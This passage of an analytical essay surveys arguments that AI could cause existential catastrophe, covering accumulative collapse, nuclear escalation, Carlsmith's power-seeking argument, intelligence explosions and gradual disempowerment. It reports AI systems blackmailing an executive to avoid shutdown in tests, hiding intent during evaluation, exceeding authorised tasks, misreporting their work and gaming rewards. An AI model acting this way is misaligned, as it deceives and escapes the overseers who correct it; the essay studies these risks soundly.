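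An AI arms race between states could raise tension between nuclear powers and make a first strike more likely. It could also divert money and attention from other dangers, or encourage developers to neglect safety, so that they eventually build an unaligned general AI system. In that last case, accumulated social damage leads to the kind of catastrophe that the decisive hypothesis describes, so someone who wanted to prevent an AI takeover would have good reason to work on the arms race.

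In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram of these connections, tension between states affects five of the six sources of risk they identify, while AI's effect on the relationship between states and citizens leads only to a lasting repressive regime. They suggest that relations between states may therefore deserve particular attention, but warn that conclusions from the diagram are "speculative at best", since one strong connection could matter more than five weak ones.

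Their diagram gives cyberattacks a much smaller role than Kasirzadeh does. They think AI's effect on cybersecurity matters for existential risk only because it changes relations between states, while in her scenario a cyberattack sets off the collapse. The two papers agree that social harms can contribute to existential risk, but they disagree about which harms matter most.

The earlier argument also needs fewer assumptions. If misinformation makes a pandemic slightly worse, it adds a little to the total risk whether or not society is near a tipping point. A reader could reject the idea of a sudden collapse and still accept that AI is a risk factor. The argument doesn't show that AI increases risk overall, though, because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately say little about its benefits. They acknowledge that AI could be very useful against the same dangers.

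### Military AI and nuclear escalation

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) examine war, the least developed part of MISTER, in more detail in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least one million people across several regions within a few years. This threshold is far below the common one of 10% of the world's population, but they still doubt that autonomous weapons alone would reach it soon.

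Their reasons are mostly practical. They discuss an estimate that small armed drones could cost $100 each and that half would hit their targets. To kill 100,000 people, an attacker would need 200,000 drones, costing $20 million, or $40 million with the means to deliver them. At the same rate, killing a million people would take two million drones. A 2019 forecast was that countries would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, but it predates the mass use of cheap drones in Ukraine and is a poor guide to production today. Another of their reasons, that states intent on mass killing already have more destructive weapons, is stronger today.

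Maas and colleagues are more worried about AI in and around nuclear forces. They found few states seriously interested in the most obvious danger, giving an AI system authority to launch. AI could also add to the danger indirectly, by speeding up a conflict until leaders have little time to check a warning. Drones could track nuclear-armed submarines, making a first strike more tempting. AI could also fill leaders' information with convincing falsehoods, or help hackers attack the command system.

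A nuclear war could begin in these conditions without anyone planning it. A government might act on false information, or human and machine errors might combine to cause an unauthorized launch. A third party might also provoke a war between two rivals, for example with a cyberattack that each blames on the other.

One of the routes they describe, through power grids and other civilian systems on which nuclear forces rely, could supply a step that MISTER lacks. An attack on a grid might also cut off part of a country's nuclear warning or communications network, and if nobody could quickly identify the attacker, leaders might mistake it for the start of a nuclear strike. The blackout would then lead to nuclear war within hours, without an economic crash or riots in between.

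Nuclear war could also make the deaths global, through famine. Maas and colleagues cite estimates that smoke from 100 bombs dropped on cities and industrial areas could reduce American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20 to 40% for five years, putting up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Some scientists dispute the models behind such estimates. In *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia (2025) judged the use of AI in nuclear command and communications to be the most serious long-term risk from military AI.

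This is a stronger argument than MISTER because it has fewer steps and ends with weapons that could certainly kill on the necessary scale. It supports the accumulative hypothesis less than it first appears to, because one badly placed AI system could be enough, even if society had not been declining beforehand.

The premise of an attack on three continents has also become easier to defend. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that AI cyber-weapons could copy themselves and hide in many parts of a network at once, which would make them much harder to contain than any physical weapon. Such a weapon would explain how one attack could reach so many grids, but it would also be a serious hazard to a society that was not already weakened.

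### How dependence makes failure abrupt

The accumulative hypothesis requires gradual damage to end in sudden collapse. A mathematical model from physics shows one way this can happen. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, a 2009 preprint by Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, gives the full derivation. Kasirzadeh cites the version published in *Nature* in 2010 as showing that local failures overload other components. In the model, however, parts fail because they lose their connection to the rest, and nothing becomes overloaded.

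The model has two networks, for example power stations and the computers that control them. Links join the nodes in each network at random. Each power station and its partner computer depend on each other. An attack destroys some power stations at random, and their partner computers fail too. Any remaining station without a path to the main connected group also fails, as does its computer. These failures isolate other computers, which fail in turn, and the process continues until only a stable core or nothing is left.

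Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial attack, *k* the average number of links per node, and *P* the share that still works at the end. For large networks, the results are:

One network alone: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

Two dependent networks: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a node is linked to the working core. With two networks, the formula squares this chance because a node and its partner both need such a link.

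The square makes the failure abrupt. When *P* is very small, the bracket is roughly *kP*. In a single network, the working core therefore shrinks smoothly to nothing as *p* falls to 1/*k*. With two networks, the right-hand side is roughly *pk*²*P*², which is much smaller than *P* when *P* is tiny. A tiny core can't sustain itself, so the core is either large or absent.

With four links per node, a single network falls apart when fewer than 25% of its nodes survive the attack. Two dependent networks collapse together below about 61%, which is 2.4554 divided by four. (The preprint's abstract gives 2.445, apparently a misprint.) If 62% of nodes survive the attack, about 37% still work after the failures stop spreading, but if 60% survive, none do. In a single network, the same drop in survivors reduces the share still working only from 55% to 53%. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020),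 a review of this research, describes the same contrast between smooth and abrupt breakdown.

An attack has to destroy 39% of the nodes to cause that collapse, so the model doesn't show that a small shock can ruin a healthy system. But the outcome changes if the networks have already lost some of their links. The table shows the results of the same equations for sparser networks.

| Average links per node | Nodes working before any attack | Random loss that destroys both networks |
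|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 39% |
| 3 | 85% | 18% |
| 2.6 | 71% | 6% |
| 2.5 | 62% | 2% |

This is the accumulative hypothesis on a small scale. Each lost link does little harm, but the networks become so fragile that losing one node in fifty makes them collapse. AI could make real systems more fragile in a similar way. A company might use it to cut spare capacity, which resembles removing links. A grid operator might also rely on AI software in data centres powered by the same grid, so the grid and the data centres would depend on each other much as the model's networks do.

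However, it models networks and doesn't estimate the risk from AI. It assumes that every node depends completely on one partner, whereas hospitals have generators and some grid operators can still work by hand. It also leaves out repairs. The losses are random, while an intelligent attacker would choose the most damaging targets. Even if a network lost all its connections, the society that relied on it might still recover.

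### Whether the hypothesis is too complex to use

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect, which would make the hypothesis useless for assessing risk. She replies that complexity is an advantage because the real world is complex too, and that it gives institutions a reason to monitor how harms interact and look for signs that a system is close to a threshold. She argues that the paperclip example is simpler but leaves out most of how AI affects society.

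The reply explains why monitoring would be valuable, but not whether it would work. It leaves setting thresholds to other research and says that reliable warning signs are still an open question. In the network model, the share of working nodes falls well before the collapse, so an observer would see the decline. But when Buldyrev and colleagues simulated networks of 128,000 nodes very close to the collapse threshold, some kept a working core and others broke up completely after attacks of almost the same size. Monitoring might therefore show that a system is in danger without predicting which shock will destroy it.

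A more serious form of the objection is that the hypothesis is hard to disprove. Supporters can point to any trouble in society as evidence, and when society seems healthy, they can say that its resilience is declining unnoticed. The best remedy is to measure directly how quickly systems recover from shocks. Kasirzadeh cites research on early-warning signals, and one common signal is that a system near a tipping point takes longer to recover from small shocks. Researchers could measure how long grid operators take to restore power after a fault, or how long trust in a news source takes to return after a convincing fake. If these times did not increase as AI spread, the hypothesis would lose much of its support.

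She concludes that there is "no inherent reason" to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be true before anyone looks at the evidence, but having no reason to rank two possibilities doesn't make them equally likely. She recognises that the hypothesis needs more support and calls for computer simulations of how AI harms combine over time, but her paper contains none. Such simulations would need realistic rates of both damage and repair, because a model in which harms only accumulate will always end in collapse.

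## The case that one misaligned AI system would be enough

Small harms lead to collapse only if repairs fall behind. A hostile AI system, unlike a blackout or a bank failure, would resist repair. According to the takeover argument, a single such system, if capable enough, could seize control of a healthy society, so the rate of repair would matter much less.

### Origins of the argument

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes the passage.

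Bostrom developed the modern argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He held that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent system would not automatically be kinder. He also held that certain intermediate goals would serve a wide range of final goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. These intermediate goals include staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. For example, an AI system whose only goal was to prove theorems couldn't prove any once switched off, and it could prove more with more computers.

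Toby Ord made a similar case in *The Precipice* (2020) and put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at about one in ten. Both writers compare people with other species. Chimpanzees now depend on human decisions for their survival, apparently because people are more intelligent.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) finds that comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they train. In the *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he nonetheless describes AI development as learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species".

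### From a useful agent to a takeover

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The report is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They understand the world well enough to predict what they could do with more computing power, or what would happen if they stopped people from switching them off.

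Companies and governments will want AI systems that can plan, because so much valuable work seems to require it. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees more intelligent than people, which design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment. Keeping them in the laboratory would be prudent, but somebody would probably give them more freedom once a pandemic began or a rival company started using them.

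Developers can't write the right objectives directly into a modern AI system, so they reward behaviour and hope that suitable objectives result. OpenAI once trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent earned the most points by going round in circles, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, without ever finishing the race. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence that AI systems satisfy stated objectives in ways their designers didn't intend. It found much less evidence for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an objective that matches the intended one during training but departs from it afterwards. This would be harder to catch, because the system could pass every test.

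Most faulty objectives pose no threat to humanity as a whole. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an AI system is meant to send electricity to two towns but supplies only one during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but engineers can still correct the fault. The system would be far more dangerous if it also sought power, for instance by breaking into other computers to improve its calculations or by locking the engineers out.

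Instrumental convergence suggests that a system that plans well will often have a reason to do such things. OpenAI observed a very simple version of this in a simulated game of hide and seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and they learned to control blocks and ramps, and even to lock away ramps useful mainly to their opponents.

A capable system could steal or earn money, run copies of itself on rented computers, pay or deceive people into working for it, and take over automated factories. None of this would be easy, since chip factories cost billions of dollars, large projects are hard to hide, and a system that outperforms any individual may still be weaker than a large organisation with good technology.

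If an AI system tried to gain power, people would often notice and shut it down. A system that understood this would have a reason to behave well during testing, and perhaps long after its release, until an attempt was likely to succeed. By then it might have copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Carlsmith doesn't assume that a single system would end up ruling the world. People could also permanently lose control to many competing AI systems.

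### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises about the period to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power are much easier to build than safe ones, yet still attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
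| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He raised his overall estimate from about 5% to above 10% in May 2022. A reader who thinks the AI agents of 2026 already make the first two premises true would also reach about 10% with the other figures unchanged.

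The fifth premise matters most for the dispute with the Cambridge view. It concerns what happens after AI systems have sought power and caused enormous damage, and Carlsmith estimates a 40% chance that people would then fail to stop them. If better defences halved that chance, they would halve the whole risk, so institutions have a substantial role in his version of the argument.

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises tends to produce a small number, which was also a problem for judging MISTER. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks how catastrophe might happen when he could have asked how the world might reach safety. If safety required six successes, each with a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all six would be only 53%.

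Carlsmith acknowledges that a catastrophe could occur even if some of his premises are false, so his method may give too low a figure. But he also suspects that such specific stories about the future are usually wrong, and he notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with already share his concern. His estimate is most useful for finding where people disagree, because two people with very different totals may disagree about only one premise.

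### Two recent versions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are far more confident of disaster in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow an AI system through training more than they design it, so they can't choose its goals, which would probably have little to do with human welfare. A superintelligence with such goals might kill people because it had other uses for the planet's resources, or to stop them from building a rival.

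Yudkowsky and Soares also think the usual way of making technology safe, which is to learn from accidents, would fail for AI. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over. If those methods failed on the first system strong enough to do so, nobody would get a second attempt.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes an AI takeover in a detailed scenario. A fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research, and one generation of them, Agent-4, develops goals of its own. Researchers find evidence of this while a Chinese competitor is close behind. In one ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor to serve its goals, and AI systems later kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down, brings in outside experts and regains control.

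Society is equally strong in both endings, which differ because of a decision a few people make before the AI system becomes too powerful to stop. The scenario can't show how likely either ending is, but it explains why people who fear a takeover usually care more about oversight of AI companies than about spare capacity in power grids.

### Why the starting strength of society might not matter

Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. In the valley picture, the AI system would head for the lowest point on the ridge, so strengthening the rest of society would help little.

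Concealment has a similar effect, because emergency plans and spare equipment don't help against a danger that nobody has noticed. Some of society's strengths could also help the AI system. Reliable electricity, fast networks and automated factories would make a rich country more useful than a poor one to a system that gained control of them.

All this assumes a very large gap in ability. Carlsmith writes that whether an attempt succeeds depends on the opposition as well as the AI system, and he expects people to have other AI systems helping to defend them. A system only somewhat better than people at hacking might succeed only against poor defences. The argument that society's strength hardly matters is therefore much more convincing if AI can improve faster than defenders can respond.

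### Whether AI research could speed itself up

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude from preliminary evidence that AI could compress years of its own progress into months or less. The group includes Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

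The mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems do more of the research and development (R&D) behind new AI systems, and the resulting better systems can do still more. Once AI matches expert researchers at running costs like today's, one leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. Anthropic reports that AI did 26% of its R&D work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March.

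Extra researchers don't always speed up progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. Chan and colleagues represent the net effect with a number *r*, the return to research effort. After full automation, progress slows if *r* is below 1, stays at the same pace if *r* is 1 and accelerates if *r* is above 1. They cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research, which are between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, the pace would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

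The assumption that *r* stays the same is a demanding one. In a simplified model, total research effort *R* produces software efficiency *S*, and the AI workforce grows in proportion to *S*:

S = Rʳ

Growth rate of S ∝ S^((r − 1)/r)

The growth rate therefore increases tenfold once efficiency has increased by a factor of 10^(r/(r − 1)). That factor is about 130 if *r* is 1.9. If *r* is 1.2, the lower end of the range, the factor is a million, and *r* would have to stay constant throughout that improvement.

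Other obstacles could slow the process. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they must, limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. The supply of internet data may grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028, although AI systems can learn from their own attempts in areas such as coding, where a computer can check the result. Large training runs can also take three months or more. Chan and colleagues say productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

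*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows for a process that only multiplies the speed of progress or quickly fizzles out. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers remain divided over whether an intelligence explosion could happen.

A rapid acceleration in AI development would make a takeover easier because people would lose the opportunity and the expertise to find faults in new systems. A misaligned system could also tamper with the development of its successors. But Chan and colleagues call these impacts uncertain. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it became superhuman in general, which would give people time to respond. AI could also speed up safety research.

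They also warn of a danger closer to the Cambridge view. AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Rapid progress could therefore leave society more vulnerable even if every AI system did what its users wanted.

### Deception and overreach in tests

Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found no public example of an AI system seeking power because of misaligned goals. She interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, and several said that such evidence played only a small part in their concern and that they relied more on conceptual arguments.

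Researchers have since produced clearer examples under artificial conditions. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment on 16 models from several developers. The researchers gave the models harmless business goals and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

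The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves or their goals, so these rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use. In a related test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. This matters for the takeover argument because it suggests that a model's good behaviour in a test it can recognise may not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere.

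OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's internal tests. In some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user.

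Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the reports don't name the evaluations or give failure rates. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* gives a possible reason. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and also stay within its limits.

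The case supports the premise that training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour developers want, even at a leading company that was looking for the problem. It supports the later premises much less strongly. The model overreached while trying to finish a task for its user, and nothing in the reports suggests that it was seeking lasting control. OpenAI also found the problem and cancelled the release, the kind of correction Carlsmith thinks might prevent a catastrophe. But the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July shows that developers don't always intervene in time.

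### Whether advanced AI would fail coherently

A takeover requires an AI system to pursue the wrong goal consistently over a long period. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI systems fail in that way or behave more like a "hot mess", with mistakes that serve no goal. They divide a model's error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency to miss in the same direction, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Suppose the correct answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same squared error, all of it from variance. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

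The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question from several models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On all of them, incoherence increased as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When they repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time.

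Larger models were not consistently more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

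Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. If they are right, the condition of society matters more, because the damage from an accident depends heavily on what the AI controls and whether anyone can take over from it.

But incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a better model could make far fewer mistakes, with less bias and less variance, and still be more incoherent. Tasks that are hard for one model may also be easy for its successors, and larger models were more coherent on easy tasks. Averaging several answers also reduced variance, though Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent often can't undo an action in the real world and try again.

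Their tasks also had well-defined correct answers, and they believe the models' training objectives roughly matched what the developers intended. They worry that when developers reward the wrong thing, bias from that mistake would dominate as models become more capable. Christiano worries about this case too, and thinks current training teaches models to pursue high scores. The blackmail experiment shows that a model can act very consistently when it has a goal and faces a threat to it. The results therefore weaken the argument that greater intelligence will automatically make AI pursue a goal coherently, but they provide little evidence about an AI that developers have unintentionally trained to pursue the wrong goal.

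### Whether most goals lead to power-seeking

One philosophical objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system would come to understand what is right and act on it. Carlsmith doubts this. If people program an AI system to lose at chess, greater intelligence will make it better at losing. It won't start trying to win just because winning is the usual aim of the game.

A more serious objection concerns instrumental convergence itself. Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to prove a version of it mathematically. As a small example of the basic idea, suppose a robot can let somebody switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four outcomes, there is a 75% chance that it will do better by staying on. If staying on let it choose among 99 outcomes, the chance would be 99%.

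However, developers don't pick goals at random, and they can train a system to accept shutdown. Staying on is also very different from disempowering humanity, which would take great effort and carry a high risk of failure. A system with modest or short-term goals might do better by cooperating with people. The mathematics shows that keeping options open is useful for many possible goals, but not which goals training will produce or how far a system would go to achieve them.

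Carlsmith concedes that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false, and that training might produce systems that never consider plans for gaining power. But he argues that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition. His argument also does not require most AI systems to seek power, since a few power-seeking systems that people had already released could be enough.

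Developers also have commercial reasons to train agents that overcome obstacles, and a user's refusal or a limit on access can be one of those obstacles. But an agent that ignores a limit to finish a task may have no further use for power once the task is done. A takeover would also require training to produce goals that last beyond the task, and none of the tests described here shows that it does.

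## The case that people lose influence while the economy keeps working

A third argument is that people could gradually lose their say in what the economy is for, even as it grows and services keep running. Companies, governments and individuals would hand more and more of their work to AI because it does the work better and more cheaply. This would require neither an AI system that seeks lasting power nor a society close to collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen.

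### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly than AI developers do, to mean the degree to which any system, including a market or a government, gives people what they want. Some of this alignment is explicit and comes from people voting, striking and boycotting companies. The rest is implicit and exists because large institutions have always needed people to run them. The implicit part is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

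A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for wages, and can afford it because someone else pays for the customer's own work. In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60% of the economy for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. People are both the main workforce and the main customers, so little economic activity would remain if the economy stopped serving them.

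Governments depend on people for taxes, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive. A ruler who needs skilled workers and a motivated army has reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers to carry out orders, and some may refuse.

Culture has a similar but weaker safeguard. Harmful beliefs often spread, but a belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear along with the community.

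AI could remove all these forms of dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI may eventually compete across nearly all mental work, including most of the new jobs people would otherwise move into. People could lose influence this way even if nobody wants that outcome. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to a faster rival, and students stop training for professions they expect AI to take over, which makes the replacement happen sooner. Armed forces face the same pressure, since refusing a superior AI system can look irresponsible, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out.

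The cultural part of the argument is more speculative, but it has a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to show a moody, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and companies trained later models on data that included this material. A few lines of prompting could then produce a similar character in models from other companies. Sydney did little damage, but it shows how a cultural pattern might spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

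### From wages to taxes to the interests of the state

The most concrete part of the argument is a loop in which the government taxes wages and can raise more revenue by spending on things that increase them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers earn 60% of national income and the government takes a third of their earnings in tax. Better schools and health care that raise earnings by 10% would add 6% of national income to wages and 2% to government revenue. If the programme costs 1% of national income, the government gets back twice what it spends, so it would have a reason to fund the programme even if it cared nothing for its citizens.

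If AI reduces the workers' share to 6%, the same improvement brings in only 0.2%, so the government loses money on it. It would gain more by building power stations for data centres.

People could lose influence without everyone losing their job. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, labour's share of the economy falls towards zero, but wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. People may also keep some work that growth doesn't depend on. Workers could therefore earn a living while contributing almost none of the state's revenue.

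If wages fell too low to live on, the natural remedy would be to tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would deal with poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also reverse the leverage between citizens and the state. Citizens would depend on government payments, while the government would no longer depend on taxing their earnings. A general strike would barely affect government revenue, but a delay in payments would hurt people within weeks.

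Citizens in that position would find it harder to defend the tax that supports them. AI companies would have more money for lobbying and advertising, and would want lower taxes and fewer limits on replacing people. If they succeeded, the government would have less to spend on schools, people would be less employable, and labour's share would shrink further. The public could normally resist this, but people would increasingly form their opinions with help from AI systems that the same companies run. AI surveillance might also let the police stop protests before they grew.

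Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so can give less attention to their citizens. *Position* (2026), a proposal for a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their citizens are fairly well off on average but have little political power, which makes the two countries better examples of lost influence than of destitution.

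Norway complicates the comparison because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast a change in where a government's money comes from. *Position* likewise urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so oil has replaced only part of what their government needs from them, and no country has yet tested what happens when all of it is replaced.

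### A society that runs well and ignores people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, perhaps through a basic income or their investments, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an imagined future around 2049 in which elections continue and elected representatives approve what AI systems recommend, but the real decisions are made earlier, when the systems form their recommendations.

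In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making things that only people want. Food could become unaffordable even if entertainment stayed cheap.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats this account and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis as a single pathway, "gradual loss of control". Both are gradual, but they end differently. In Kasirzadeh's main scenario, the power grid fails and society collapses. Under absolute disempowerment, the grid could work perfectly but send most of its electricity to data centres because people could no longer afford it.

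The difference affects what researchers should measure. Slower recovery from power cuts would support the accumulative hypothesis, but a country could restore electricity faster every year and still lose the ability to decide who receives it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make.

The argument also fits awkwardly into the formula of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, because it doesn't need a separate shock. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for this by counting gradual institutional change as a possible hazardous process. It treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it.

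Whether the milder outcome is a catastrophe depends partly on values. Kulveit and colleagues consider it one even if living standards never fall, because humanity would have lost the power to direct its resources towards its own ends. Their view fits Bostrom's broad definition of existential risk.

### Christiano's two stories of failure

Six years earlier, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) had combined gradual loss of influence with sudden breakdown. Christiano thought failure would probably not match the usual picture, in which a malicious AI system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. He was on OpenAI's safety team when he spoke to Bergal (2019) later that year for *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*.

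Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time. A campaign can try thousands of messages on a voter, Bob, and keep whichever ones make him more likely to support a candidate, Alice. It can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to measure that. AI makes both kinds of task easier, but it helps much more with the kind that is easy to measure.

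Over time, what people measure diverges from what they care about. The police reduce the number of reported crimes by suppressing complaints. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing their regulators. Investors grow rich on paper and try to use their money to change the world, but their advisers only persuade them that they have succeeded. People correct the early cases by choosing better measures, but eventually the system becomes too complicated to correct without AI, which is itself optimising for something measurable. Many people sense that something is wrong, but there may never be a moment when everyone agrees on it.

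Christiano's account resembles gradual disempowerment, but he presents both parts as what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people could lose influence even if each AI system followed its instructions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and considers disempowerment the baseline outcome even after developers learn to align AI with its user.

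In the second part of Christiano's story, some AI systems seek influence. Training could favour these systems, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Like Carlsmith's power-seeking systems, they would behave well under testing. At first, they gain influence by being useful. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, and people deal with the failure. Christiano argues that if society succeeds in stopping small failures, it may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as a warning.

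Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. Behaving well is then no longer the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a period of "heightened vulnerability", such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong in response to a local shock and make it worse. The worsening shock pushes other systems into conditions unlike those they were trained in, and frightened people add to the confusion.

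This story includes every part of the risk formula. The influence-seeking systems are a hazard, dependence on automation is a vulnerability, and the chain of failures is amplification. A researcher at CSER could have given much the same account, though this one came from the Bay Area. Christiano says the breakdown's immediate effects might be hard to distinguish from those of any other complex, brittle system failing. Unlike those failures, this one leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably can't get rid of.

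He also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and find that nothing happens. Their attempts to respond fail in the same way. He allows that very fast progress would make events more like the usual picture of takeover, with the same basic problems occurring inside one AI laboratory.

Christiano gave no probabilities and admitted that any precise story of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. The second part shares the main weakness of the takeover argument, because it assumes training will produce systems that seek influence for its own sake or for some distant goal. The first part doesn't need that assumption, but its later steps assume that people would keep falling behind in correcting bad measures, even with AI's help.

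### Whether owners and voters could keep control

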